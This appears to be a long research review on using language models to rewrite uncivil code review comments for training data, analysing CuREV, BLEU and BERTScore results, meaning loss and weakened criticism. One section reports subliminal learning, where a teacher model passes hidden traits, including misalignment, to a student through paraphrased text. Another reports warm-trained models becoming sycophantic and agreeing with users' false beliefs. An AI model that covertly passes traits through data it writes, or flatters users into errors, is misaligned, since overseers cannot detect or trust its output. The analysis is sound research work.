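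For CuREV+, the researchers counted a comment as weak if Llama had labelled it uncivil or scored it below 7 for clarity or conciseness. Llama rewrote the 77,824 weak comments, and the other 92,894 kept their original wording. For each rewrite, Llama also received ten randomly chosen good comments by human reviewers as examples of style. Raising the score cut-off by one point would have left only 47,297 comments unchanged.

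The original comments' average grades for clarity and conciseness seem to be swapped in both papers on CuREV. The papers report that rewriting raised average clarity from 6.89 to 8.96 and conciseness from 7.71 to 8.05. But civil comments, which make up almost 99% of the original data, averaged 7.75 for clarity and 6.93 for conciseness. The overall averages must therefore be about 7.71 for clarity and 6.89 for conciseness. With the two averages switched back, rewriting improved clarity by 16% instead of 30%, and conciseness by 17% instead of 4%.

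### What the higher BLEU scores mean

To test the effect on comment generation, Ben Sghaier and colleagues picked 20,000 comments that exist in all three versions of the dataset. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct separately on each version, using 15,000 comments for training and 5,000 for testing. This sample excludes the comments dropped as irrelevant, so any difference between the models comes from the rewriting. The table also includes code refinement results, which came from a different kind of experiment.

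| Version of the comments | Comment generation: BLEU | Code refinement: CodeBLEU | Code refinement: exact matches in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.71 | 0.36 | 408 |
| CuREV | 11.26 | 0.44 | 445 |
| CuREV+ | 11.05 | 0.49 | 463 |

The model trained on CuREV's rewritten comments scored 46% higher on BLEU than the model trained on the originals. But the researchers scored the first model against rewritten test comments and the second against comments as human reviewers wrote them. If rewritten comments are easier to predict, the CuREV model will score higher even if it is no better at finding problems in code.

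Uniform wording makes comments easier to predict. Suppose a rewritten test comment is "Consider adding a unit test for this method" and the model writes "Consider adding a null check for this value". The requests are different, but the comments share five of their eight words and three of their seven pairs of adjacent words, which raises the model's BLEU score. Two human comments making the same two requests, such as "Needs a test" and "What if it's null?", have no words in common.

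Ben Sghaier and colleagues acknowledge that the frequent use of "consider" may have inflated CuREV's score. It can't be the whole explanation, however. Only 6% of CuREV+ comments begin with that word, compared with 74% in CuREV, yet CuREV+ kept 94% of the gain in BLEU. (The researchers report one score per version, so the small gap between CuREV and CuREV+ could easily be noise.)

Another likely reason is that Llama added details from the code. One reviewer asked why a modifier was "package" and suggested making it private. Both rewrites of the comment also name the variable, `booleanProperties`. The model being tested is given the same code change, so it can match such names by copying them. Some of the added detail is a real improvement, since a comment that names the variable is more useful. BLEU can't separate that improvement from the effect of more predictable wording.

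A generated comment can be close to the reference without being right, as an example from the first CuREV paper shows. A code change added an import of `javax.servlet.http.Part`, and the rewritten reference comment is a question about why the import is needed. The model trained on CuREV generated a comment suggesting that the import be removed because the code did not use it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues call this comment accurate and close to the reference. But the code change they display contains only import lines, which don't show whether the rest of the file uses the import, so the model had no apparent basis for saying it was unused.

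A fairer test would score all three models against the same comments, or have people judge their output without knowing which model wrote it. Liu and colleagues scored their models against a common set of valid human comments, and filtering the training data raised BLEU by 12.4–13.0%. This gives some idea of what better training data can achieve when the comments used for scoring stay the same, but it doesn't prove that CuREV's 46% is inflated, because the two studies used different models and data.

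### How much of the gain comes from civility

If the test set was typical, about 60 of its 5,000 original comments were uncivil. If the first model had scored zero on all of these and rewriting had raised their scores to CuREV's average of 11.26, the overall score would have risen by only 0.14 points (0.0123 × 11.26), assuming BLEU is averaged over comments. That would explain 4% of the actual gain of 3.55 points.

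Rewriting uncivil comments could also help by improving the training data, but only about 185 of the 15,000 training examples were uncivil, and most of the rewriting addressed other faults. Even among the weak comments that Llama rewrote for CuREV+, it had labelled at most 2.8% as uncivil and had marked the rest down for clarity or conciseness.

The experiment therefore provides evidence about rewriting for clarity, but hardly any about rewriting for politeness. To isolate the effect of politeness, researchers could rewrite only the 2,172 comments that Llama marked as uncivil. BLEU would probably not detect the difference, so they would need to measure how often the resulting model writes uncivil comments.

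### Better instructions for code refinement

In the code refinement experiment, Ben Sghaier and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder without further training. They gave it the file, the code change and one version of the review comment, and asked it to make the requested edit. The introduction to their first paper attributes the 22% gain in CodeBLEU to fine-tuning on CuREV, but the description of the experiment makes clear that only the input changed.

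CodeBLEU measures how similar the model's edit is to the developer's, in code structure as well as wording. It rose from 0.36 with the original comments to 0.49 with CuREV+. Exact matches rose much less, from 2.0% to 2.3% of the examples. If the two versions had been tested on separate samples, a difference that small would fall just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). Both were tested on the same 20,000 examples, which makes the comparison more sensitive, but the researchers don't report how many matches each version gained and lost.

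The rewritten comments may have helped partly because a stronger model wrote them with access to the code change. Llama-3.1-70B, which did the rewriting, has about ten times as many parameters as DeepSeek-Coder. When it turned a vague remark into a specific request, it partly decided what to edit. Llama labeled 62.6% of the original comments as asking for a particular action, compared with 90.2% in CuREV and 92.2% in CuREV+. Researchers could measure the effect of wording alone by having Llama rewrite the comments without seeing the code.

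CuREV+ gave better results than CuREV even though more than half of its comments were in their original wording. That suggests rewriting an already clear comment doesn't help a refinement model and may even make it perform worse. The ten human examples in each prompt may also have improved the rewrites of the weak comments, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

These results are more useful for running a model than for training one. A team that wants a coding model to act on a confusing or abusive comment can have another model rewrite the comment first, without changing any training data. The rewrite could still change what the reviewer asked for, which is a separate problem.

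### Everything begins with "consider"

Llama rewrote every comment and made most of them sound alike. In CuREV, 126,340 comments (74%) begin with "consider", including 17,560 that begin with "consider adding a". The next most common first word, "the", opens only 8% of comments. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that Llama uses "consider" as a formal and professional way to start a suggestion.

CuREV+ is much more varied. The most common first word in its comments is "can", at 8%, followed by "consider" at 6%. Thousands of comments begin with "please", "why" or "nit" (reviewers' shorthand for a minor point). The comments also overlap less with each other. Self-BLEU, which measures how much each comment overlaps with the rest of the dataset, is 0.143 for CuREV+ and 0.247 for CuREV. The two datasets have similarly rich vocabularies, so they differ mainly in how they combine words. Of all the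 three-word sequences in CuREV+, 53% are distinct, compared with 49% in CuREV.

The researchers did not report these measures for the original comments, so their results don't show how much variety CuREV+ lost. It probably lost some, because the same model rewrote 46% of the comments.

A model trained on CuREV would learn to start comments with "consider", and could do so more often than CuREV's comments do. If the first word did not depend on the code, a model that imitated CuREV perfectly would start 74% of its comments this way. At a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely words even more likely, the share would be about 98%. A developer who receives dozens of such comments may find it hard to tell which ones matter.

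This is a large drawback for removing a small amount of incivility. Rewriting only the uncivil comments would leave almost 99% of the dataset in the reviewers' own words, so even if every rewrite began with "consider", the effect on the dataset as a whole would be slight.

### Rewriting compared with dropping

Neither CuREV paper compares rewriting uncivil comments with deleting them. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) makes this comparison for toxic sentences in general text. The researchers pretrained small language models on 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, transcribed speech to children, Wikipedia and similar material. Despite the child-friendly sources, classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers read a sample of 200 and found that the vast majority did contain slurs or aggressive language.

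They compared models trained on four versions of this text:

| Version | Language performance | Stereotype bias |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Baseline | Baseline |
| Toxic sentences rewritten by Llama-3.3-70B | Slightly better | Slightly lower |
| Toxic sentences dropped | Slightly worse | Clearly lower |
| As many non-toxic sentences dropped | Slightly worse | Not lowered as much |

The last version, with harmless sentences removed, is the control that Longpre and colleagues' experiments on filtered web pages lacked. Removing harmless sentences hurt performance as much as removing toxic ones, so the loss came from having less text rather than from losing toxic text in particular. Rewriting avoided that loss because it kept all the sentences except the 0.42% that Llama failed to detoxify.

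However, rewriting reduced bias surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewritten sentences may have carried Llama's style and biases into the data. A simpler explanation is that a rewrite can remove the offensive words but keep the offensive idea. The researchers prompted Llama to make each sentence non-toxic without changing its meaning, and those instructions conflict when the meaning is a stereotype.

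Rewriting a code review comment could remove the insult but leave the condescension. A rewriting model might turn "Anyone with a week of Python knows it crashes on an empty list" into "As a basic Python principle, this should handle empty lists". A toxicity classifier probably wouldn't flag the second version, but it still implies that the author lacks basic knowledge. A model trained on such rewrites could learn to be condescending in polite language.

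The experiment is only loosely relevant to review comments. The researchers measured bias by checking whether a model preferred stereotyped sentences to alternatives, and did not measure how often it wrote toxic text. Their models learned to fill in missing words and were far too small to act as assistants. The researchers repeated another of their experiments with different random seeds and got consistent results, but they report no repeats for these four versions, even though some of their results differed only slightly.

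Still, the design would suit code review well. Each model took about 30 GPU-hours to train, and fine-tuning a small model on review comments would not need much more. Researchers could compare models trained on the original CodeReviewer comments with models trained on versions that had the uncivil comments rewritten, the uncivil comments removed, or the same number of civil comments removed.

### Rewriting a whole toxic dataset

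A more elaborate method can make the rewriting more thorough. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote a dataset of hate speech and then fine-tuned existing models on the result. To rewrite the dataset, they instructed a base model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite the toxic text and used a smaller model, fine-tuned on the hate speech, as a warning system.

At each step, the method compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token. It finds the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly compared with the base model, and lowers their scores before the base model chooses:

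new score = base score − α · |toxic model's score|

The method applies the subtraction only to the selected tokens. The strength of the subtraction, α, is between 0 and 1 and grows with the difference between the two models' predictions. With a larger α, the method also selects more tokens. The base model writes 18 candidates for each text, at six temperatures. The method keeps the candidate that best combines low toxicity, as measured by the Detoxify classifier, with similarity in meaning to the original.

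The researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on 640 of these rewritten texts. They then gave it statements about minority groups from ToxiGen and collected 25 continuations of each. For the kinds of hate that the training data covered, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.54 to 0.18. (The starting point of 0.42 in the abstract is the score of the best competing methods, not the original model.) For statements about disability, which the training data did not cover, the share fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

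Rewriting text with instructions alone, the approach used for CuREV, worked much less well in GPT2-XL, where training on the rewritten text lowered the share only to 0.48. In three larger models, though, instructions alone produced most of the reduction. In OPT-6.7B, for example, they lowered the share from 0.79 to 0.19, and the full method lowered it to 0.16.

These results don't show that rewriting is necessary. Shao and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on 640 ordinary non-toxic texts for comparison. Gehman and colleagues reduced GPT-2's toxicity considerably by training it further on non-toxic web documents that nobody had rewritten. Shao and colleagues also used Detoxify both to select the rewrites and to score the models, so their results miss any toxicity that Detoxify can't detect.

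The fine-tuned models also wrote less varied text. For GPT2-XL, the ratio of distinct word pairs to output length fell by about half, from 0.43 to 0.22. The training data was not noticeably monotonous, unlike CuREV's. The rewritten texts had slightly more distinct word pairs and triples than the originals, so the variety of a rewritten dataset may not be enough to predict the variety of a model's output.

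Some of the published rewrites also support the explanation that rewriting can remove offensive words but keep the hostile idea. One replaces a slur for Jews with "the Jews" but still claims that they have taken control. Another turns a threat to stab a Muslim family into a wish to "intervene harshly". The researchers say that rewriting may weaken features such as sarcasm and emotional intensity, which are common in uncivil review comments.

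### Traits passed on by the rewriting model

Rewriting comments with a language model creates a less obvious risk. A model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits even when the output never mentions them, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues first showed this in 2025 by telling a "teacher" model to love owls and then having it write sequences of numbers. After training on the numbers, a "student" copy of the same model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher that had been made misaligned passed on its misalignment, also through number sequences.

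In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether this also happens through rewriting. They started with 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as descriptions of microscopes. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase the sentences as faithfully as it could. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words related to the animal. The researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it about its favourite animal. They trained a control model on paraphrases written without that instruction.

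The student model whose teacher preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did. The difference for eagles was 11.1 points. The effect was small for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls, so transmission is far from certain even under favourable conditions.

The meaning of the sentences made little difference. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Reading the rewritten comments therefore wouldn't reveal the problem, so someone preparing a dataset would have to test the rewriting model itself for unwanted traits, as Gisler and colleagues suggest.

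*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which passed on a preference for tigers by paraphrasing a general set of instructions and answers. The paper traces the transmission to a single steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that shifts its behaviour when strengthened. This may explain why the effect seems to need closely related models, since the same direction should have much the same effect in two copies of a model, but there is no reason to expect that in two models trained separately. Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence for transmission between different models as mixed. In one experiment that found such transmission, the training text still contained hints of the trait.

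On this evidence, CuREV carries little risk of subliminal learning for the model its creators trained, because Llama-3.1-70B wrote the comments and the model trained on them was DeepSeek-Coder, from a different developer. The risk would be greater if the copy of Llama-3.1-70B that wrote the comments had been given an unusual trait, through its instructions or earlier training, and someone then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on them. An ordinary copy would have little to pass on, since in Gisler and colleagues' control, paraphrases by a teacher without a special preference did not noticeably change the student's preference.

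The fine-tuning method may matter too. Ben Sghaier and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to this method. If that is right, training all the weights could avoid the problem, though it would take more computing power.

The known examples also come from training data written entirely by the teacher. Rewrites make up all of CuREV's comments and 46% of CuREV+'s. If only the uncivil comments were rewritten, that share would fall to about 1%. No one appears to have tested whether a trait can pass through so few paraphrases mixed with human text.

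## Does a comment mean the same after it is made polite?

Making a comment polite often changes its meaning. Language models are good at removing rude words, but they can turn a question into a recommendation, make an urgent request sound optional or add a reason the reviewer never gave. The usual similarity scores can miss these changes, so anyone who rewrites comments for training needs other checks as well.

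### One comment and its two rewrites

In their 2026 paper, Ben Sghaier and colleagues print ten review comments next to the versions in CuREV and CuREV+, the datasets for which Llama-3.1-70B reworded comments. They marked only one of the ten originals as needing more civility. Its author writes "welcome to the fucking world of TS ids" and then asks, apparently, whether -1 or 0 stands for an invalid id. (TS may be short for TypeScript, although that isn't one of the dataset's nine languages.)

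| Part of the comment | Original | CuREV | CuREV+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | Present | Removed | Removed |
| Complaint that TS ids are a nuisance | Present | Lost | Lost |
| Question | Does -1 or 0 mean invalid? | Lost; recommends 0 instead of -1 | Lost; proposes using neither |
| Alternative | None | None | Invented: "a more explicit value or an exception" |
| Reason | None | Invented: "consistency with standard error handling conventions" | Invented: a clearer sign of whether the item exists |
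| Method name | Absent | Absent | Added: `findItemByObjectId` |

Both rewrites are civil but lose the reviewer's question. The reviewer may have only wanted to know which value the system uses, in which case the author only needed to answer. CuREV's reason is also doubtful. Many standard functions, such as `indexOf` in JavaScript, return -1 when they find nothing, because 0 is a valid position. If 0 is a valid id in this project, following the advice would create a bug. The CuREV+ version may be better engineering advice, but it comes from Llama, not the reviewer. Removing only the rudeness would have given something like "Is -1 or 0 the invalid value for TS ids?"

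The invented content affects both training tasks. In comment generation, the model learns to make a firm recommendation where the reviewer had a doubt, and to support it with a convention that nobody checked. In code refinement, the model receives an instruction to return 0, but the target is whatever edit the developer made after reading the reviewer's original question.

Llama changed some of the civil comments in similar ways. One reviewer suggested "type ReactionData" with a "maybe?". The CuREV version suggests defining a type with that name, which is probably what the reviewer meant. The CuREV+ version suggests giving `ReactionData` some other type and makes up `FooType` as an example.

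Llama's own labels suggest that such changes are common. It classed 12.8% of the original comments, or about 22,600, as descriptive, which means they state an observation without asking for anything. Only 1,621 comments in CuREV have that label. Even if all 5,895 comments that the researchers dropped as irrelevant were descriptive, about 15,000 others must have lost the label in rewriting. By the same reasoning, at least 9,000 comments stopped being classed as requests for clarification. Some of these changes are harmless, since a comment such as "This crashes on an empty list" already implies that the author should fix the bug. Others may do harm, like the change to the question about ids.

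### Measuring how much meaning survives

To check that the rewrites kept their meaning, Ben Sghaier and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token. A language model, in this case RoBERTa-large, turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on its context. BERTScore then finds the most similar token in the other text:

precision = average best match for the rewrite's tokens

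recall = average best match for the original's tokens

The final score combines the two, with a maximum of 1. It averaged 0.836 for CuREV and 0.896 for the rewritten comments in CuREV+.

This score may barely change if the polite version invents a reason that the original comment didn't give. The invented reason lowers precision only if its tokens lack good matches in the original, and it has little effect on recall. Reversing a recommendation may change the score even less, since "return 0 instead of -1" and "return -1 instead of 0" contain the same words.

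Unrelated sentences also get high scores. A Hugging Face forum thread, *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, discusses a score of 0.86 for "who are you" and "look at the dogs". BERTScore's developers therefore offer a rescaled version, in which 0 is the average score b of randomly paired sentences:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

The tool's documentation, *bert-score 0.3.13*, gives an example in which rescaling changes a raw score of 0.959 to 0.759, so b must be about 0.831 for RoBERTa-large, almost the same as CuREV's score of 0.836. After rescaling, CuREV would score about 0.03 and CuREV+ about 0.38.

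Ben Sghaier and colleagues probably didn't rescale their scores, though they don't say. CuREV's scores have a spread of only 0.019. If that were the spread after rescaling, most raw scores would lie within a few thousandths of each other, which is implausible for such varied comments. CuREV's rewrites are clearly related to the originals, and a baseline from general text may not suit short technical comments. Still, a raw score of 0.836 is not good evidence that the rewrites kept the original meaning.

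The researchers interpret the gap between 0.836 and 0.896 as a sign that rewriting only weak comments preserves meaning better. But CuREV's average includes comments that were already good, while the CuREV+ average covers only the weak ones. This difference probably can't explain the whole gap, because if 0.019 is a standard deviation, CuREV's average for the weak comments alone is at most about 0.86. So the CuREV+ rewrites do seem to stay closer to the original wording, perhaps because Llama saw human examples. Similar wording doesn't guarantee the same meaning, though, as the comment about ids shows.

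In *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews*, Anindya, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had several language models rewrite the toxic comments from their detector's training data and chose GPT-4o's versions. They then used the pairs of original and rewritten comments to train Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough for quick suggestions in a browser. This rewriter, part of their ToxiShield extension, changed the tone of 95% of comments but scored only 67% for content preservation.

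The study's overall score of 84% makes the loss of content less visible. It matches the harmonic mean of the scores for tone, content and fluency (fluency scored 97%). Multiplying the three scores, which is closer to how some other studies combine them, gives 62%.

Removing an insult also lowers a content score, so a score of 67% doesn't mean that a third of the technical meaning disappeared. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested rewriting on toxic sentences from the internet. Even rewrites by people scored only 77% for similarity to the originals, though Anindya and colleagues may have used a different measure. A rewriter can also score well on similarity by changing too little. One older system reached 89% but left 18% of the sentences toxic. Another removed the toxicity from 95% of sentences but scored only 59% for similarity. Its developers had trained it on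 pairs written by ChatGPT, which tends to rewrite whole sentences.

Making a comment polite can also change its meaning when a technical name contains a word that sounds rude. One developer proposed renaming something to `is_disgusting_for`, since the old name implied that an item in the program felt disgust. ToxiShield classified this harmless comment as toxic because of the word "disgusting". If a rewriter then replaced the name with a nicer one, it would change the code the developer requested.

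### Does politeness weaken criticism?

A rewrite can keep a request and still make it sound less important. In CuREV, Llama weakened three comments that were already civil. One reviewer wrote, "Move constants at the top of the class, where they should be," and the rewrite begins, "Consider placing constants at the top". Another reviewer called it "important" to check that a variable exists before using it, and the rewrite again uses "Consider". A third wrote that a change "looks incorrect", and Llama changed this to a concern that it "might be incorrect".

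Rude words can also show the author how serious a problem is, or why the reviewer wants a change. Zhuo and colleagues discuss a comment that proposes removing a game's anti-cheat feature because it is "more of a pain in the ass". The profane phrase gives the main reason for the proposal. Deleting it would leave a request with little justification, but replacing it with "more trouble than it's worth" would keep the reason.

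The clearest examples of weakened criticism come from scientific peer review. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection*, Luo, Peterson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to make 35 harsh sentences friendlier while keeping the original critique. They judged 28 of the rewrites (80%) favourable. With so few sentences, the true rate could be from about 64% to 90%.

One of the failures reversed the criticism. A reviewer had criticized a paper's novelty as "incremental". GPT-3.5 kept the word but called it "a positive aspect of the study". This rewrite would pass a toxicity classifier, and it might also score high on similarity because most of the words match.

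Some of the rewrites that the evaluators preferred also weakened the criticism. "Wrong and confusing" notation became notation that "could benefit from clarification and correction". A paper with "so many errors" that it needed "serious rewriting" became one with "several errors" that "would benefit from a thorough revision". The evaluators mainly judged whether the rewrites were less toxic, so the 80% doesn't measure how often the rewrites kept the criticism as severe as it was.

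Luo and colleagues also point out that a model can hardly make vague criticism more constructive without reading the paper under review, and they recommend asking the reviewer for details instead. Nobody can do that for a comment in an old dataset, so a rewriter that turns "This is a mess" into a specific request has to guess what the reviewer meant.

Hedging may also make code authors less likely to act on a comment. *A dataset for identifying actionable feedback in collaborative software development* (Meyers, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) compared two sets of review comments from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Code authors had marked 2,994 of the comments "Done", and in 97% of the cases that the researchers checked, they had made a matching change. For the other 800, the researchers found no sign of action. The comments that code authors acted on were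 more polite and formal on average, but also shorter and less uncertain.

If these differences reflect cause and effect, a reviewer should be polite without sounding unsure. "Please check the length before dividing" is polite and definite. "It might be worth thinking about a length check" is also polite, but it suggests that the bug may not be real.

The study can't establish cause and effect, although Meyers and colleagues write that phrasing "strongly influences" whether people act. Requests for small fixes, such as correcting a spelling mistake, are easy to phrase politely and easy to carry out. Authors are also less likely to click "Done" on a question. The comparison left out comments that authors acted on without clicking the button, which made up 61% of the sample from which the 800 came.

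Harsh comments can also affect the people who receive them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* associates toxic reviews with stress and burnout, and *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications Using Psycholinguistics and Moral Foundations* (2024) adds lower motivation and productivity. Both rely on earlier research. Luo and colleagues cite a survey in which 58% of 1,106 respondents had received an unprofessional peer review. Targets of incivility in the Linux emails most often stopped replying, and people who stop replying are less likely to fix the code.

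These effects are a good reason to remove insults, but they don't require weaker criticism. "This crashes on an empty list" makes the severity clear without attacking anyone.

### Training a model to sound warm

Rewriting training data in a friendlier style can change a model's accuracy as well as its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot responses sound warmer while preserving their meaning and facts, and checked 50 of the rewrites. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses and tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

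The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on average. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the gap was 11 points. A code review model that showed the same tendency to agree with users' mistakes, called sycophancy, might approve a bug because the author seemed confident.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations:

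- They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates changed by between a 3-point increase and a 13-point decrease, so fine-tuning alone didn't explain the damage.
- Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- The warm models did about as well as before on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.

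The researchers did not train a model on the original responses. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added this comparison, using a larger set of 15,870 conversations and three models with about 8 billion parameters. Training on the original responses did about as much damage as training on warm ones, and sometimes more. They argue that the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. Their results for writing code show no penalty for warmth:

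| Model | Before fine-tuning | After original responses | After warm responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 44% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 63% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 63% | 61% | 66% |

The test has only 164 problems, so the small differences between the last two columns could be noise.

Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold training left larger models roughly as accurate as before, which is hard to explain by a mismatch in the data alone. Any fine-tuning may damage small models more easily. Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training also makes models easier to trick into producing harmful content. To test whether this comes from warmth itself or from how researchers build the data, they pair disagreeable users with warm, calming replies.

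Removing insults from review comments is quite different from warmth training, in which Ibrahim and colleagues added empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. Deleting "Did you even run this?" adds none of these, and "This crashes on an empty list. Check the length before dividing" is much closer to the cold style. Asking for an encouraging or friendly tone, as Luo and colleagues' prompt did, is closer to warmth training, so asking for a neutral tone seems safer for training data.

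### Checks on a rewrite

Anyone building a dataset can test each rewrite before using it:

1. Compare the technical details. A script can list the numbers, code names and negations in both versions and flag any that disappear. It should also flag new ones, unless they come from the code change. `is_disgusting_for` has to survive exactly as written.
2. Compare the type of comment. A question should remain a question and an order should remain an order. CuREV's labels for requests, observations and clarifications could serve this purpose, and this check would have caught both versions of the comment about ids.
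3. Compare the claims in both directions. A person or a second model lists every problem, request and reason in each version. Anything missing from the rewrite is a loss, and anything that appears only in the rewrite is an invention. CuREV's "standard error handling conventions" would fail.
4. Compare the strength. Luo and colleagues' annotators treated a word as assertive, not toxic, if removing it weakened the criticism and it wasn't on their list of emotive language. By that rule, "important" and "crashes" should stay, while "even" in "Did you even run this?" can go.
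5. Compare the resulting edits. A coding model can try to carry out each version of the comment. If the two edits differ, a person should find out why. The developer's actual revision, which the refinement data includes, can help settle which reading was right.

Similarity scores are still useful for finding the worst rewrites. Yu and colleagues discarded training pairs that scored below 0.5, which slightly improved the rewriter they trained on the rest. A dataset builder could set a cut-off for review comments by scoring each original against the rewrite of a different comment. A real pair that scores no higher than these mismatched pairs needs checking.

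If a rewrite fails, the simplest fix is to go back to the original comment and delete only the insult. People could check every rewrite by hand if they rewrote only the uncivil comments.

The trained model needs testing too, because Ibrahim and colleagues' models became less accurate even though the rewriting was supposed to preserve every fact. One test is to give the model code with known bugs, once on its own and once with a note from its author insisting that it works. If a model trained on rewritten comments misses more bugs than one trained on the originals, especially with the note, the rewriting has changed more than the comments' tone.

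## What is gained by keeping uncivil comments?

Keeping uncivil comments could make a model's rudeness easier to remove later. This has some experimental support, but only from pretraining on far more toxic text than review data contains. Keeping them could also plausibly prepare coding agents for rude feedback, though no one appears to have tested this. Tools for moderating developer forums also need real examples of incivility. None of these benefits is a good reason to train a model to write uncivil comments.

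### Why toxic text might help

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) makes the strongest argument for keeping toxic text. It argues that a model that has seen plenty of toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so later training can suppress it with fewer side effects.

A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. Pushing the activity the opposite way, called steering, makes the model express less of the concept. But a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap, and pushing on one concept also moves others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

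entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. If toxicity and blunt disagreement had an overlap of 0.8, lowering toxicity by 10 units would also lower disagreement by 8.

The researchers first tested the idea on a tiny model with four dimensions, which had to represent 12 kinds of sequence. Even a perfect arrangement would have an average entanglement of at least 0.43, and the model's average was about 0.8. When one kind of sequence was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the others. Its entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added more examples of it.

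In review data, contempt usually comes with criticism. A model trained on too little contempt might not separate the two well, so steering it away from contempt could also make it report fewer bugs. This would be a good reason to keep uncivil comments, but nobody seems to have measured whether the concepts of contempt and criticism overlap in a code review model.

### The 4chan experiment

Li and colleagues then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The training data for each version included the same amount of text from C4, the collection of filtered web pages. Posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, made up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of 5%. The researchers trained each version twice, on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

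To test how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the activity of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The classifiers distinguished toxic statements in ToxiGen from harmless ones. When 4chan text made up 25% of the models' training data, average classifier accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than with none, but more heads reached high accuracy. This matters for steering because the researchers steered only the 30 most accurate heads.

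They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is a Perspective score from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
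|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With strong steering, the same model was far less toxic than the one trained on clean text. But strong steering badly damaged the model. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means it gave each actual next token a little over half as much probability as before. Less coherent output could explain some of the fall in toxicity.

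The results with weak steering are better evidence. The 4chan model with weak steering had lower toxicity and lower loss than the clean model with strong steering. The advantage was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where the 4chan model with medium steering had a toxicity score of 14.3 and the clean model with strong steering had 13.3, at almost the same loss.

The last two rows are more relevant to most developers, who rely on training more than on steering. Ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions left the two models almost equally toxic. This is hardly a benefit, but fine-tuning did remove the extra toxicity that the 4chan text had caused. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, showed a clear benefit. It lowered the 4chan model's score by 22 points and the clean model's by less than 3, with little difference in loss.

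The 4chan text did little harm to the models' general abilities, with average scores on eight standard tests staying at 51–52%. It may also have made the steered model harder to attack. An automated search for prompts that elicit harmful answers succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests, compared with 46% for the steered clean model, but this difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13, treating the two results as independent).

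The researchers did not run a control that added the same amount of harmless forum text, so they can't separate the effect of toxicity from that of informal conversation. Informal conversation seems unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain part of it.

### From 4chan to code review

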